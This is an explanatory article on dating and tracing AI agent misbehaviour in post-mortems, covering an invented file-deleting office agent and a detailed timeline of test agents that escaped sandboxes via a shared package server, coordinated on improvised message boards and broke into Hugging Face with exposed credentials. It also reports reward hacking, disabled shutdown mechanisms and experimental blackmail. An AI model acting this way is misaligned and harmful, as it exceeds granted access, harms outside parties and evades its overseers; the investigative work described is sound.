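# Post-mortem analysis of a misbehaving AI system: what can be determined about when the behaviour began and what caused it

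## What does it mean to ask when an AI system began to misbehave?

In a post-mortem analysis of an AI system that did harm, investigators reconstruct what the system did, try to determine when the behaviour began, and look for its cause. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have long had formal procedures of this kind. AI developers came to need them once they let their systems act on computers with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, measures whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which such a system acted clearly against its user's intention.

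After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR asked developers to investigate the worst incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two areas that METR wants investigators to cover. The first is the scope and character of the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions, and whether they tried to deceive anyone. The second is the root cause, especially whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour. Knowing when the behaviour began matters to both, but "began" can mean several things because developers build these systems in stages, and each stage leaves its own records.

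### How developers make a model, and what records remain

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, which are numbers learned in training rather than written by hand, determine how it responds. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably carry out instructions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Many developers also add fine-tuning, which consists of shorter rounds of training on chosen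 examples.

A grader can only score what its designers thought to check, so a model sometimes earns a high score in a way they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026) gives an example from training. The agent's task was to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, reached the hidden original and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

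During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the next version, so the model does not keep learning from its users. This helps investigators date when the misbehaviour began.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, passes text to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. An episode is one run on one task, from the first instruction to the end. Its transcript is the stored record of the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and the transcript includes it if the developer keeps it. Developers often test and train agents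 in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the public internet and the company's own systems.

Training leaves checkpoints, training data, scored transcripts and notes of what the developer changed between versions. Running the system leaves transcripts, the scaffolding's logs and traces on whatever machines the agent touched, and a sandbox may add a log of the network connections the agent attempted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches this evidence to the causes it can reveal. It distinguishes system factors (how the developer trained and configured the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information in that episode) and "cognitive errors" (observable flaws in how the agent took in its inputs, interpreted them, chose or acted). Notes of changes between versions can reveal only system factors, and details of the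 tools only contextual ones. The model's reasoning and actions can reveal all three, so the transcript is the natural place to start.

### Five dates for one deletion

Take an invented case. A firm uses an agent to keep its shared drive in order, and the agent's instructions confine it to one folder, the archive. The developer released the underlying model on 2 March 2026. In June the agent destroys some contracts. An inquiry with access to everything, including the developer's training records, finds this:

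| Date | What happened | What began | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | In a training task on a full disk, the model deletes files it had no permission to touch. The grader checks only that the backup finished, and gives full marks. | The first training event that rewarded the behaviour | Scored training transcripts |
| 9 January 2026 | The checkpoint of this date deletes other people's files in 3 of 100 test runs. The checkpoint of 2 January did so in none. | The first checkpoint that would act so if given the chance | Saved weights, which investigators test afterwards |
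| 17 April 2026 | At the firm, the agent runs short of space and writes that it could clear another team's folder. It then finds room elsewhere. | The first recorded reasoning towards such an act | Chain of thought |
| 6 May 2026 | The agent empties a folder outside the archive. The contents were old duplicates and nobody notices. | The first act outside the task's limits | Tool calls and the drive's own log |
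| 23 June 2026 | The agent empties another folder outside the archive, with signed contracts of which no copy exists. | The first harmful act | The loss itself |

The dates span a little over seven months, and each is a correct answer to the question of when the trouble began.

The firm and its insurer will probably care most about 23 June, but that date is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. The agent did the same thing on 6 May, and only the contents of the folder differed, so whether its behaviour caused harm depended partly on luck.

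An act outside the task's limits is a better marker, if somebody can state the limits. METR scores each incident in its catalogue for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and separately for deception. In the invented case the limit is a named folder, but real limits are often vaguer. OpenAI reports that most of the cheating it found in training consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history (the stored earlier states of a piece of software), and that hidden shortcuts are often what a developer wants from a capable agent. An investigator who counts a looked-up answer as misbehaviour will therefore report a much earlier start than one who counts only break-ins. Investigators must also decide whether training episodes count. If they do, the first act outside the limits in the invented case happened in November, not May.

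Recorded reasoning can give an early warning, as it does on 17 April, but some would deny that an agent misbehaves when it writes down an option and doesn't act on it. The record is also incomplete. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the right answer into test questions. The hints often changed the model's answer, but its written reasoning acknowledged them in only 20–30% of cases. A behaviour can therefore begin without any sign of it in the recorded reasoning.

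The checkpoint of 9 January marks the start of a tendency, which is a model's readiness to act in a certain way when circumstances prompt it, whether or not it has done so yet. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish this from capability, the ability to perform the act. A model may be able to delete a folder on request but have no inclination to do it unasked. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* also separates tests of what models can do from tests of whether they will misbehave.

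Researchers have been able to locate when misbehaviour began when they had checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined a harmful behaviour that arose by itself in one late training stage of OLMo 2, whose makers had published intermediate checkpoints, so copies from before and after the stage could be compared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked the onset more closely by saving checkpoints throughout a 40-step run that fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which can also produce misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. The last checkpoint without it came at step 8 for one model and step 36 for a close relative, so even under laboratory conditions, the onset found in one model cannot be assumed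 for another.

A tendency can also exist long before anyone sees an act. If the firm's drive runs short of space once each working day, and the agent clears a forbidden folder 3% of the times this happens, the average wait for the first deletion is 33 working days, or nearly seven weeks. If a thousand firms use the same agent in the same way, the first deletion at any of them will almost certainly come on the first day. The date of the first act therefore depends on how heavily people use the system as well as on its tendency to misbehave.

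The remaining candidate, the training event of 14 November, may not be the real beginning, because one reward shifts the weights very little and a tendency usually needs many. OpenAI found that the rate at which the model probed its surroundings out of bounds rose over the course of a training run, which suggests gradual accumulation more than a single episode. Some misbehaviour has no such training event at all. In May 2025 xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation, and Grok began to raise alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that xAI itself attributed the behaviour to the change of prompt, so a search of the training records would not have found its origin.

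### Onset as an interval

From here on, "onset" means the point at which the behaviour under investigation began, given a stated definition of that behaviour. Even with a fixed definition, investigators can seldom identify the exact day of onset, but they can usually identify two days between which it fell.

Medical researchers have a method for estimating when an infection began. *Interpreting HIV diagnostic histories into infection time estimates* (Grebe, Facente et al., 2019) applies it to HIV, which no test detects immediately after exposure. Each test has a typical delay before it turns positive. If a patient tests negative at time $t_1$ on a test with delay $d_1$, an infection before $t_1 - d_1$ would probably have shown up. If the patient tests positive at $t_2$ on a test with delay $d_2$, the infection probably happened before $t_2 - d_2$. The plausible interval therefore runs from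 $t_1 - d_1$ to $t_2 - d_2$. For example, if both tests have a delay of 30 days and the patient was negative on 13 September and positive on 4 February, the plausible interval is 14 August to 5 January.

Without the negative test, the interval in which the infection could have begun has no known start. *Viral Loads Within 6 Weeks After Diagnosis of HIV Infection*, a study of national surveillance data, defines the diagnosis date as the earliest date of objective evidence of infection. For infections diagnosed in 2015, the estimated median gap between infection and diagnosis was three years.

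The earliest confirmed date of an AI system's misbehaviour is the date of the earliest instance that investigators have found in the records. Like the date of a diagnosis, it shows only that onset was no later. If the firm's investigators know at first only about the contracts, their earliest confirmed date is 23 June. When they find the duplicates, it moves back to 6 May. Finding an even earlier instance would move it back again, and it can move forward only if the earliest instance turns out to be a false alarm.

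To set the other end of the interval, investigators need a period that somebody searched and found clean. If they go through the drive's log from 2 March to 5 May and find no deletion outside the archive, they can date the first such act at the firm to 6 May, provided that the search would have caught an earlier one. A log that records deletions but not overwritten files supports a narrower claim. The dates an inquiry covers also limit what it can show. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered 26 June to 13 July for the Hugging Face incident, and a search of that period cannot show that the weeks before it were clean.

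Grebe and colleagues measure a test's sensitivity by its chance of detecting an infection of a given age. Among several negative results, the one from the most sensitive test narrows the interval most. Similarly, one thorough search of transcripts that finds nothing is better evidence than several quick ones. Grebe and colleagues also warn that results from different tests on the same person may be correlated, just as two searches for the same keywords tend to miss the same episodes. Checkpoint tests can also miss the behaviour. A checkpoint that deletes files in 3% of runs would complete 100 runs without a deletion about one time in twenty, so the clean result for 2 January is decent evidence but not proof.

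The agent acted on 6 May with weights that had not changed since the release on 2 March, so any tendency the weights contributed was in place by 2 March. This moves the upper bound two months earlier, much as the delay $d_2$ does for a positive blood test. The inference fails if the firm or the developer changed the agent's instructions between those dates, because the new instructions might account for the act.

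Unlike an HIV infection, which happens once and stays, a tendency can grow gradually, fade and return. The date of its onset therefore depends on the threshold chosen, such as one run in a hundred. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment as the experimenters alternated the training data. An earlier result, in which a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, had turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the data. The experimenters also found no reproducible change in the models' internal representations that consistently predicted onset. One clean checkpoint therefore does not guarantee that every earlier checkpoint was clean, and the estimated interval for a tendency's onset is only as reliable as the behavioural test used to detect it.

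### Why "malicious" is not something a log can date

People who ask when a system turned bad often mean when it became malicious, but a record of its acts does not settle its purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines a bad act as misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The deletion of 23 June could be either. The model may have taken the contracts for duplicates, or it may have registered the limit and ignored it, and the drive's log would look the same in both cases.

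This is a practical worry, because alarming behaviour has often had a more mundane explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases. In an experiment by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This behaviour, which looks like self-preservation, disappeared when the experimenters made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs of a scenario that threatened it with deletion. The rate fell to 18% without a prompt instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. That instruction explains much of the blackmail, but the remaining rate is still high.

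*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, acknowledges that researchers have no ground truth about why a model acts, and uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. It judges that one of its subjects, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts on coding tasks because of a real disposition towards less effort. The experiments produced no sign that the model was also acting against what it took to be the user's wishes, but confounding factors kept the researchers from ruling this out.

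Some researchers would stop describing AI systems in terms of purposes. Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of AI "scheming" with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, in which observers who were fond of the animals read too much into anecdotes and skipped control conditions. They call for an end to unwarranted mentalistic language. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Trilemma* (2026) instead defends words such as "goal" because they help predict behaviour. Someone who attributes a goal to an agent halfway through an episode can forecast the second half far better than someone who does not. The paper grants, however, that it is often difficult to establish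 that an agent did something intentionally. Its defence is reasonable, but a purpose attributed because it predicts behaviour is still a hypothesis. Investigators need to test it in new situations and cannot infer it from the time of a tool call.

Asking about a system's purpose is part of the harder half of an inquiry, the search for the mechanism that produced the behaviour. The mechanism might be reward hacking learned in training, a hidden behaviour that someone planted, a misleading instruction or a machine fault. Investigators can know exactly when a behaviour began without knowing its mechanism. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. The release date was clear, but even OpenAI, which had made all the changes, was unsure of the cause. In the statement that Ezell and colleagues quote, the company said only that changes which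 had each looked beneficial "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined.

The office agent poses the same difficulty even though all five of its dates are known. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing a job whatever the consequences. Someone at the firm may have added a line in April telling the agent to free up space however it could. Or a fault in the scaffolding may have cut the sentence about the archive from the model's input, so the model never received the limit it broke. A fuller timeline might rule out one of these causes, for instance if it showed that the line was added after the first deletion. To choose among the rest, investigators would have to change one condition at a time and see whether the deletions stop.

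## When did the agents that broke into Hugging Face begin to misbehave?

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, has at least eight possible onset dates, compared with five for the invented office agent. Only one of the three main investigations looked at all of them.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents worked in sandboxes, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network that many of them shared. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them used the server as a message board and as a route to the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally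 exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they used some of these to break into Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to look for clues to how ExploitGym's scorer worked. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model, an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

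Hugging Face, the victim, combined its own platform logs with the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces an extract from Hugging Face's technical timeline. The extract covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July, 02:28 UTC, and 13 July, 14:14 UTC. OpenAI examined its servers, transcripts and training runs, and outside advisers checked the main findings. It published a report of nearly forty pages on 26 August, which ends with a dated table of events. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

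OpenAI limited the METR inquiry to the period from 26 June onwards, and the inquiry's scope excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's own report. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the package server was rebuilt on 6 July. It shows an agent coming across a message board on 26 June, which gives them some evidence of their own for that date. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account for almost everything before the rebuild.

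### Eight candidate dates

All times are in UTC. Everything in the table except the last row happened before the agents took any data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What happened | What began, on this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | An agent writes a file to the package server. | Known writing of arbitrary files to the server |
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to break through the package server to the internet, and fails. | Attempts to get past the sandbox's limits, in OpenAI's narrative |
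| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. | Messages between agents meant to work alone |
| 13 May | An agent looks for the same file with a Hugging Face user's exposed credential. | Use of other people's credentials |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the package server. | Unsanctioned internet access by this route |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain administrator rights on the server. | Control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure |
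| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board on the rebuilt server. | The coordination that led to the attack |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server returns internal data to an agent. | Disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers |

The first and last dates are 82 days apart.

The file written on 20 April is the earliest event in the table and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's narrative starts on 8 May and omits it, and the table doesn't describe the file's contents or the agent's task. The agents had a shared login for the server so that they could install software, and on 8 May another agent wrote a file there as a by-product of its failed break-in. The April file may have been an accident, a harmless test or an early attempt at something worse. OpenAI calls it only the earliest confirmed write of 2026 on this one server, and a later entry in the table refers to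 a second server of the same kind.

The attempt of 8 May is much clearer. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet from material behind Google Drive links, which it could not open because it had no internet access. After reasoning at length about possible solutions, it attacked the only service it could reach. The misbehaviour began that day if the first attempt counts, or on 26 May if an attempt has to succeed.

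The note of 12 May, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", was almost trivial by comparison. The agent did not have to break in to leave it, because the shared login allowed agents to store files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's chain of thought, in which it considered leaving a note and thought it unlikely to work. The note matters because, from the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board.

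The 13 May event counts as the onset of misbehaviour if onset is defined as unauthorised access, but not if it is defined as escape from the sandbox. The agent involved had permission to use the internet, so it did not escape, but it used a stranger's credential on Hugging Face, which other agents broke into two months later.

OpenAI's table dates the first use of the package server as a relay to arbitrary outside hosts to 26 May, but lists another "first" for arbitrary destinations on 4 June without explaining the difference. OpenAI's narrative and public summary both use 26 May, which is probably the better date for unsanctioned access in general. On the evening of 26 May, agents in unrelated research also used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion.

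The intrusion itself has more than one possible starting time. An agent first extracted internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, but the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server came at 16:07. The break-in therefore began eleven and a half hours later if it is defined as the agents running their own commands. The reported times also differ for the outside machine the agents used as a base. The writer Philipp Dubach notes that Hugging Face recovered a command run there with full privileges at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the first code execution on a customer's machine at the cloud company Modal at 08:30 that day, and the first confirmed full privileges at 11:34. If both companies mean the same machine, Hugging Face's evidence places the agents there several hours before OpenAI's earliest confirmed time.

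### Two times for one message board

The reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August appear to give different times for the start of the new message board on 8 July. OpenAI's table lists the first write to it at 16:01, while Wijk and colleagues put the start of the main board at about 23:00. They add that some agents were already communicating by 17:00 on a board in another part of the package server, which was active roughly five hours before the main one.

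OpenAI's entry describes messages in the names of directories, which is how the main board worked. The earlier board used a different feature of the server. This is evidence against the explanation that OpenAI dated the earlier board and METR the later one.

The actions of the agent that founded the main board suggest a better explanation. It discovered that it could create directories on the server and made some test entries. About seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it used a directory name to ask other agents for help. Seven hours before 23:00 is 16:00, almost exactly OpenAI's time of 16:01, so OpenAI may have dated the first directory while Wijk and colleagues dated the first message. This is only a conjecture, because neither report makes the connection and OpenAI calls its event a message-board write. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct their timestamps,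 but they expect only small errors, which would not explain a seven-hour difference.

The same ambiguity explains the gap between 20 April and 12 May. In both cases an agent wrote to the server some time before any agent is known to have used it to send a message. An investigator studying coordination should count from the message, and one studying when agents first had the means to coordinate should count from the write.

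### When people noticed

An internal team at OpenAI saw parts of this behaviour while it was happening. Around 26 May, the team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

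Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the server. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication, although the team in May and the responders in June had both come across the board.

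Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts on the package server. On 20 July, responders investigating this activity found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Nine days after the first data left Hugging Face's servers, the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

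Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its response to the alert of 27 June is harder to excuse than its response to the observation in May. In May, the team had seen one agent reading notes on a package server, which gave it little reason to expect an attack on another company. By 27 June, the responders understood how the agents communicated and moved through the network, and the intrusion was still two weeks away.

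Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the intrusion. In July, OpenAI paused the agents' activity, closed the known route to administrator rights and wiped the message board, but agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online. A similar pause and repair in June might only have delayed them. Cutting the sandboxes off from the package server altogether, as OpenAI did from 20 July, would probably have worked better. By OpenAI's own estimate, the monitor of written reasoning it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate concerns the events of July, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught the first attempts in May.

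Investigators reconstructed most of the May chronology afterwards, but the internal team saw the message board while agents were using it. If OpenAI's account of that observation is accurate, agents were communicating without permission by late May at the latest, even if some of the reconstructed times are wrong.

### How the public account moved back in time

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an intruder that spread through several internal clusters "over a weekend", which must have been 11 and 12 July. The company knew then that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used. The company's technical timeline, which the security company Elastic dates to 27 July, puts the start earlier, on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing on other people's machines.

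Hugging Face later corrected its description of the attack's length. Dubach explains that the campaign Hugging Face had reconstructed lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside its infrastructure. Both figures come from the same records, but the longer one includes the time the agents spent preparing before they got in.

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also got into accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). This did not change the incident's known start date. That date shifted substantially on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. They traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, according to Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes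 for months* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison compiled a more specific chronology from the video of the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). In his chronology, OpenAI started the training run in which an agent misbehaved on 7 May, and the first attack on the package server came on 8 May. No misbehaviour is known from 7 May itself.

OpenAI's report of 26 August then added the file of 20 April. Its public summary, released the same day, starts its timeline on 12 May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) divides the story into a lead-up from May, the main part of the attack from 8 July and a peak from 11 to 13 July. A reader could therefore find the beginning given as 20 April, 8 May, 12 May or 8 July, depending on which account they read and how much of it.

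Between 16 July and 26 August, the earliest date in the public account moved back from 11 July to 20 April. Further searching explains part of the change, which does not necessarily mean that anyone gave a false date. But some OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May and June, so the company had part of this history before the intrusion, even if the people handling the incident had not yet put it together.

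The timeline changed again in September, when *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported findings by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the network, though they found no sign that it led to a breach. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched what OpenAI's agents were known to do.

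OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found. Its August report describes an agent using one exposed credential that day to look for a file. Taking over two accounts and sending files to the servers seems to go further, as the researchers told Reuters. Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face* (2026) treats the finding as adding to OpenAI's timeline without contradicting it. That is fair about the order of events, but one entry may need correcting. OpenAI's table dates the earliest confirmed file written to an external platform to 26 May. That date is 13 days too late if Wiedermann-Moeller is right and the files sent to the servers count as written in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised table.

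His discovery also shows that the developer's records are not always enough. Reuters reports that outside researchers have linked further incidents to OpenAI's agents, including one that affected RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. According to two unnamed people, OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. Other organisations may hold logs of earlier events that nobody has yet connected with these agents.

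### Did the behaviour begin in May?

The news site CyberScoop wrote in a headline summarising OpenAI's August report that the behaviour behind the intrusion "formed in May". The evidence supports that date well for some meanings of "began", but for others the date is too early, too late or impossible to check.

The first documented attempt to get past the sandbox's limits and the first known message between agents both date from May. Either behaviour could have begun earlier, because OpenAI does not report searching any earlier period and finding it clean. The unexplained file of 20 April is also a reason to be careful about the date. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards "since at least May 2026". This is more accurate than the headline because "at least" allows for an earlier start.

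The earliest published reasoning towards such an act also dates from May. The 8 May agent reasoned for a long time before it attacked the server. OpenAI has released only short extracts of its models' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent had considered such an act in March and found another solution.

The date of the first harm depends on whose harm is counted. Hugging Face lost data from its servers on 11 July, but OpenAI had already lost the use of its package server on 4 July. The user whose credential an agent used on 13 May was arguably the first victim, although the credential was already public and OpenAI describes nothing worse than a search for a file. Someone who dates the trouble from the breach that made the news would therefore put its start two months after the May incident.

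The behaviour on the July message boards may have continued from May or started afresh. The rebuild on 6 July erased the old messages, so the agents of 8 July could not have learned from them directly. The agent that founded the main board did not know about the other board that had appeared earlier that day. Yet OpenAI's table lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server within twelve hours of its coming online. Something that survived the wipe must have brought the behaviour back, and the chronology fits two explanations. One is a tendency in the weights. OpenAI notes that the internal research model had gone through training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. The other is the circumstances, since the new agents again faced impossible tasks and shared a server with many others.

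The May date is least certain as the onset of the tendency in the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI was training several models at the time. According to Willison's chronology, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, which matches OpenAI's description of the internal research model. If they are the same model, the model most responsible for the intrusion was not yet in training when the first agents misbehaved in May. On 26 June, an agent running on the internal research model used newly gained administrator rights to create a lasting account on the package server, so the tendency was probably present by then. If the two models are the same, the tendency probably emerged in that model during the 15 days between these dates.

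The lower end of that interval is poorly supported, though, because OpenAI says several training runs "contributed" to the internal research model, and the model may have inherited the tendency from one that had already learned it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and its tendency must have had a separate onset, which OpenAI hasn't dated. Out-of-bounds probing rose during one of the contributing runs, but this doesn't settle when the behaviour began, because OpenAI gave only the stage of training at which the rise occurred.

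## How is a timeline rebuilt from logs and transcripts?

Most of the procedure for building timelines of computer intrusions also works for AI agents. Investigators preserve the evidence, convert its timestamps to one standard, work out who or what caused each event, and merge the separate records into one sequence. Attribution is the hardest step to adapt, because hundreds of copies of one model may act through the same account.

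### Preserving the evidence

Evidence on a computer can last for years or for less than a second, so Brezinski and Killalea's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227, 2002) recommends collecting the most short-lived evidence first. Its sample order starts with the processor and memory, moves on to temporary files and disks, and ends with archived backups. It also warns against switching a machine off before collection is complete, because that destroys the contents of its memory. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), also asks investigators to consider how useful each source is likely to be and how much effort it takes to obtain.

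An AI agent's sandbox is often the first evidence to be lost, because a developer may create it for a single episode and then delete it, along with its files and running programs. Transcripts usually last longer, but parts of them can go missing. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that when an agent's container (the isolated environment in which its commands ran) was reset, the most recent part of its transcript was lost. Saved weights do not change, so investigators can collect them later.

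Responders also have to stop the damage, and the quickest way is often to wipe the machine. On 5 July OpenAI took its compromised package server offline but preserved its storage before starting a new server. The preserved storage probably let OpenAI later date events on the old server, including the unexplained file of 20 April.

Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while it was fighting off the intrusion, according to the summary that Schneier reproduces. Without those logs, it would have known little about the two days of preparation before the agents reached its servers.

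Investigators then copy what they have collected and work on the copies. They compute a hash of each original, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since it was collected. The log may still have been wrong or incomplete before then.

### Putting the clocks on one standard

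RFC 3227 recommends that investigators note how far each machine's clock differs from UTC and state whether each timestamp is in UTC or local time. A time-zone mistake usually shifts an event by a whole number of hours, while a badly set clock can shift it by any amount.

OpenAI's time for the start of the message board on 8 July is seven hours earlier than the one Wijk and colleagues give. San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, is seven hours behind UTC in July. Copying a Californian time into the table without converting it would produce the same gap.

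Other entries make a time-zone mistake across the whole table unlikely. Wijk and colleagues, who give their times in UTC, put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July (OpenAI gives 09:41), the first disclosure of internal data at about 04:40 on 11 July (OpenAI gives 04:38), and the first command on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 that day (OpenAI gives 16:07). The two accounts aren't fully independent, since both rest on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew partly on the other inquiry, but their agreement would be hard to explain if the table were in local time.

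The single entry for 8 July may contain a mistake, but a simpler explanation is that the two reports dated different steps by the same agent. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the original log entry.

### Ordering events without reliable clocks

Investigators can sometimes establish the order of events without any timestamps. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out the method in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He defined a relation, written $a \to b$ and read "$a$ happened before $b$", which holds in three cases:

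1. $a$ and $b$ occur in the same process, and $a$ comes first.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt.
3. There is some event $c$ such that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds, Lamport calls the events concurrent. They may have happened hours apart, but the chain of messages doesn't show which came first. For an AI agent, the "process" can be one episode, because a transcript lists the agent's steps in order even if it gives no times. Leaving a note on a server counts as sending a message, and reading the note counts as receiving it.

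Return to the invented firm whose agent emptied a folder of signed contracts on 23 June. Suppose the firm also ran a second agent that kept an index of its documents, and the two could exchange messages. Investigators collect three logs, one from each agent's machine and one from the shared drive, and sort the entries by recorded time:

| Recorded time | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:00 | Clean-up agent | Asks the index agent what the folder contains |
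| 10:03:00 | Clean-up agent | Reads the reply: "duplicates only" |
| 10:04:29 | Clean-up agent | Sends the command to empty the folder |
| 10:04:30 | Shared drive | Empties the folder |
| 10:05:02 | Index agent | Receives the question |
| 10:06:10 | Index agent | Writes the reply: "duplicates only" |

At least some of the timestamps must be wrong, because they show the clean-up agent reading the index agent's mistaken reply three minutes before it was written. They also show that the contracts were gone before the index agent received the question. If that order is right, the reply could not have contributed to the loss, but it may be wrong too.

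The messages establish the real order of events without any clock times. The index agent received the question, then wrote the reply. The clean-up agent read the reply, then sent the command, and the drive carried it out.

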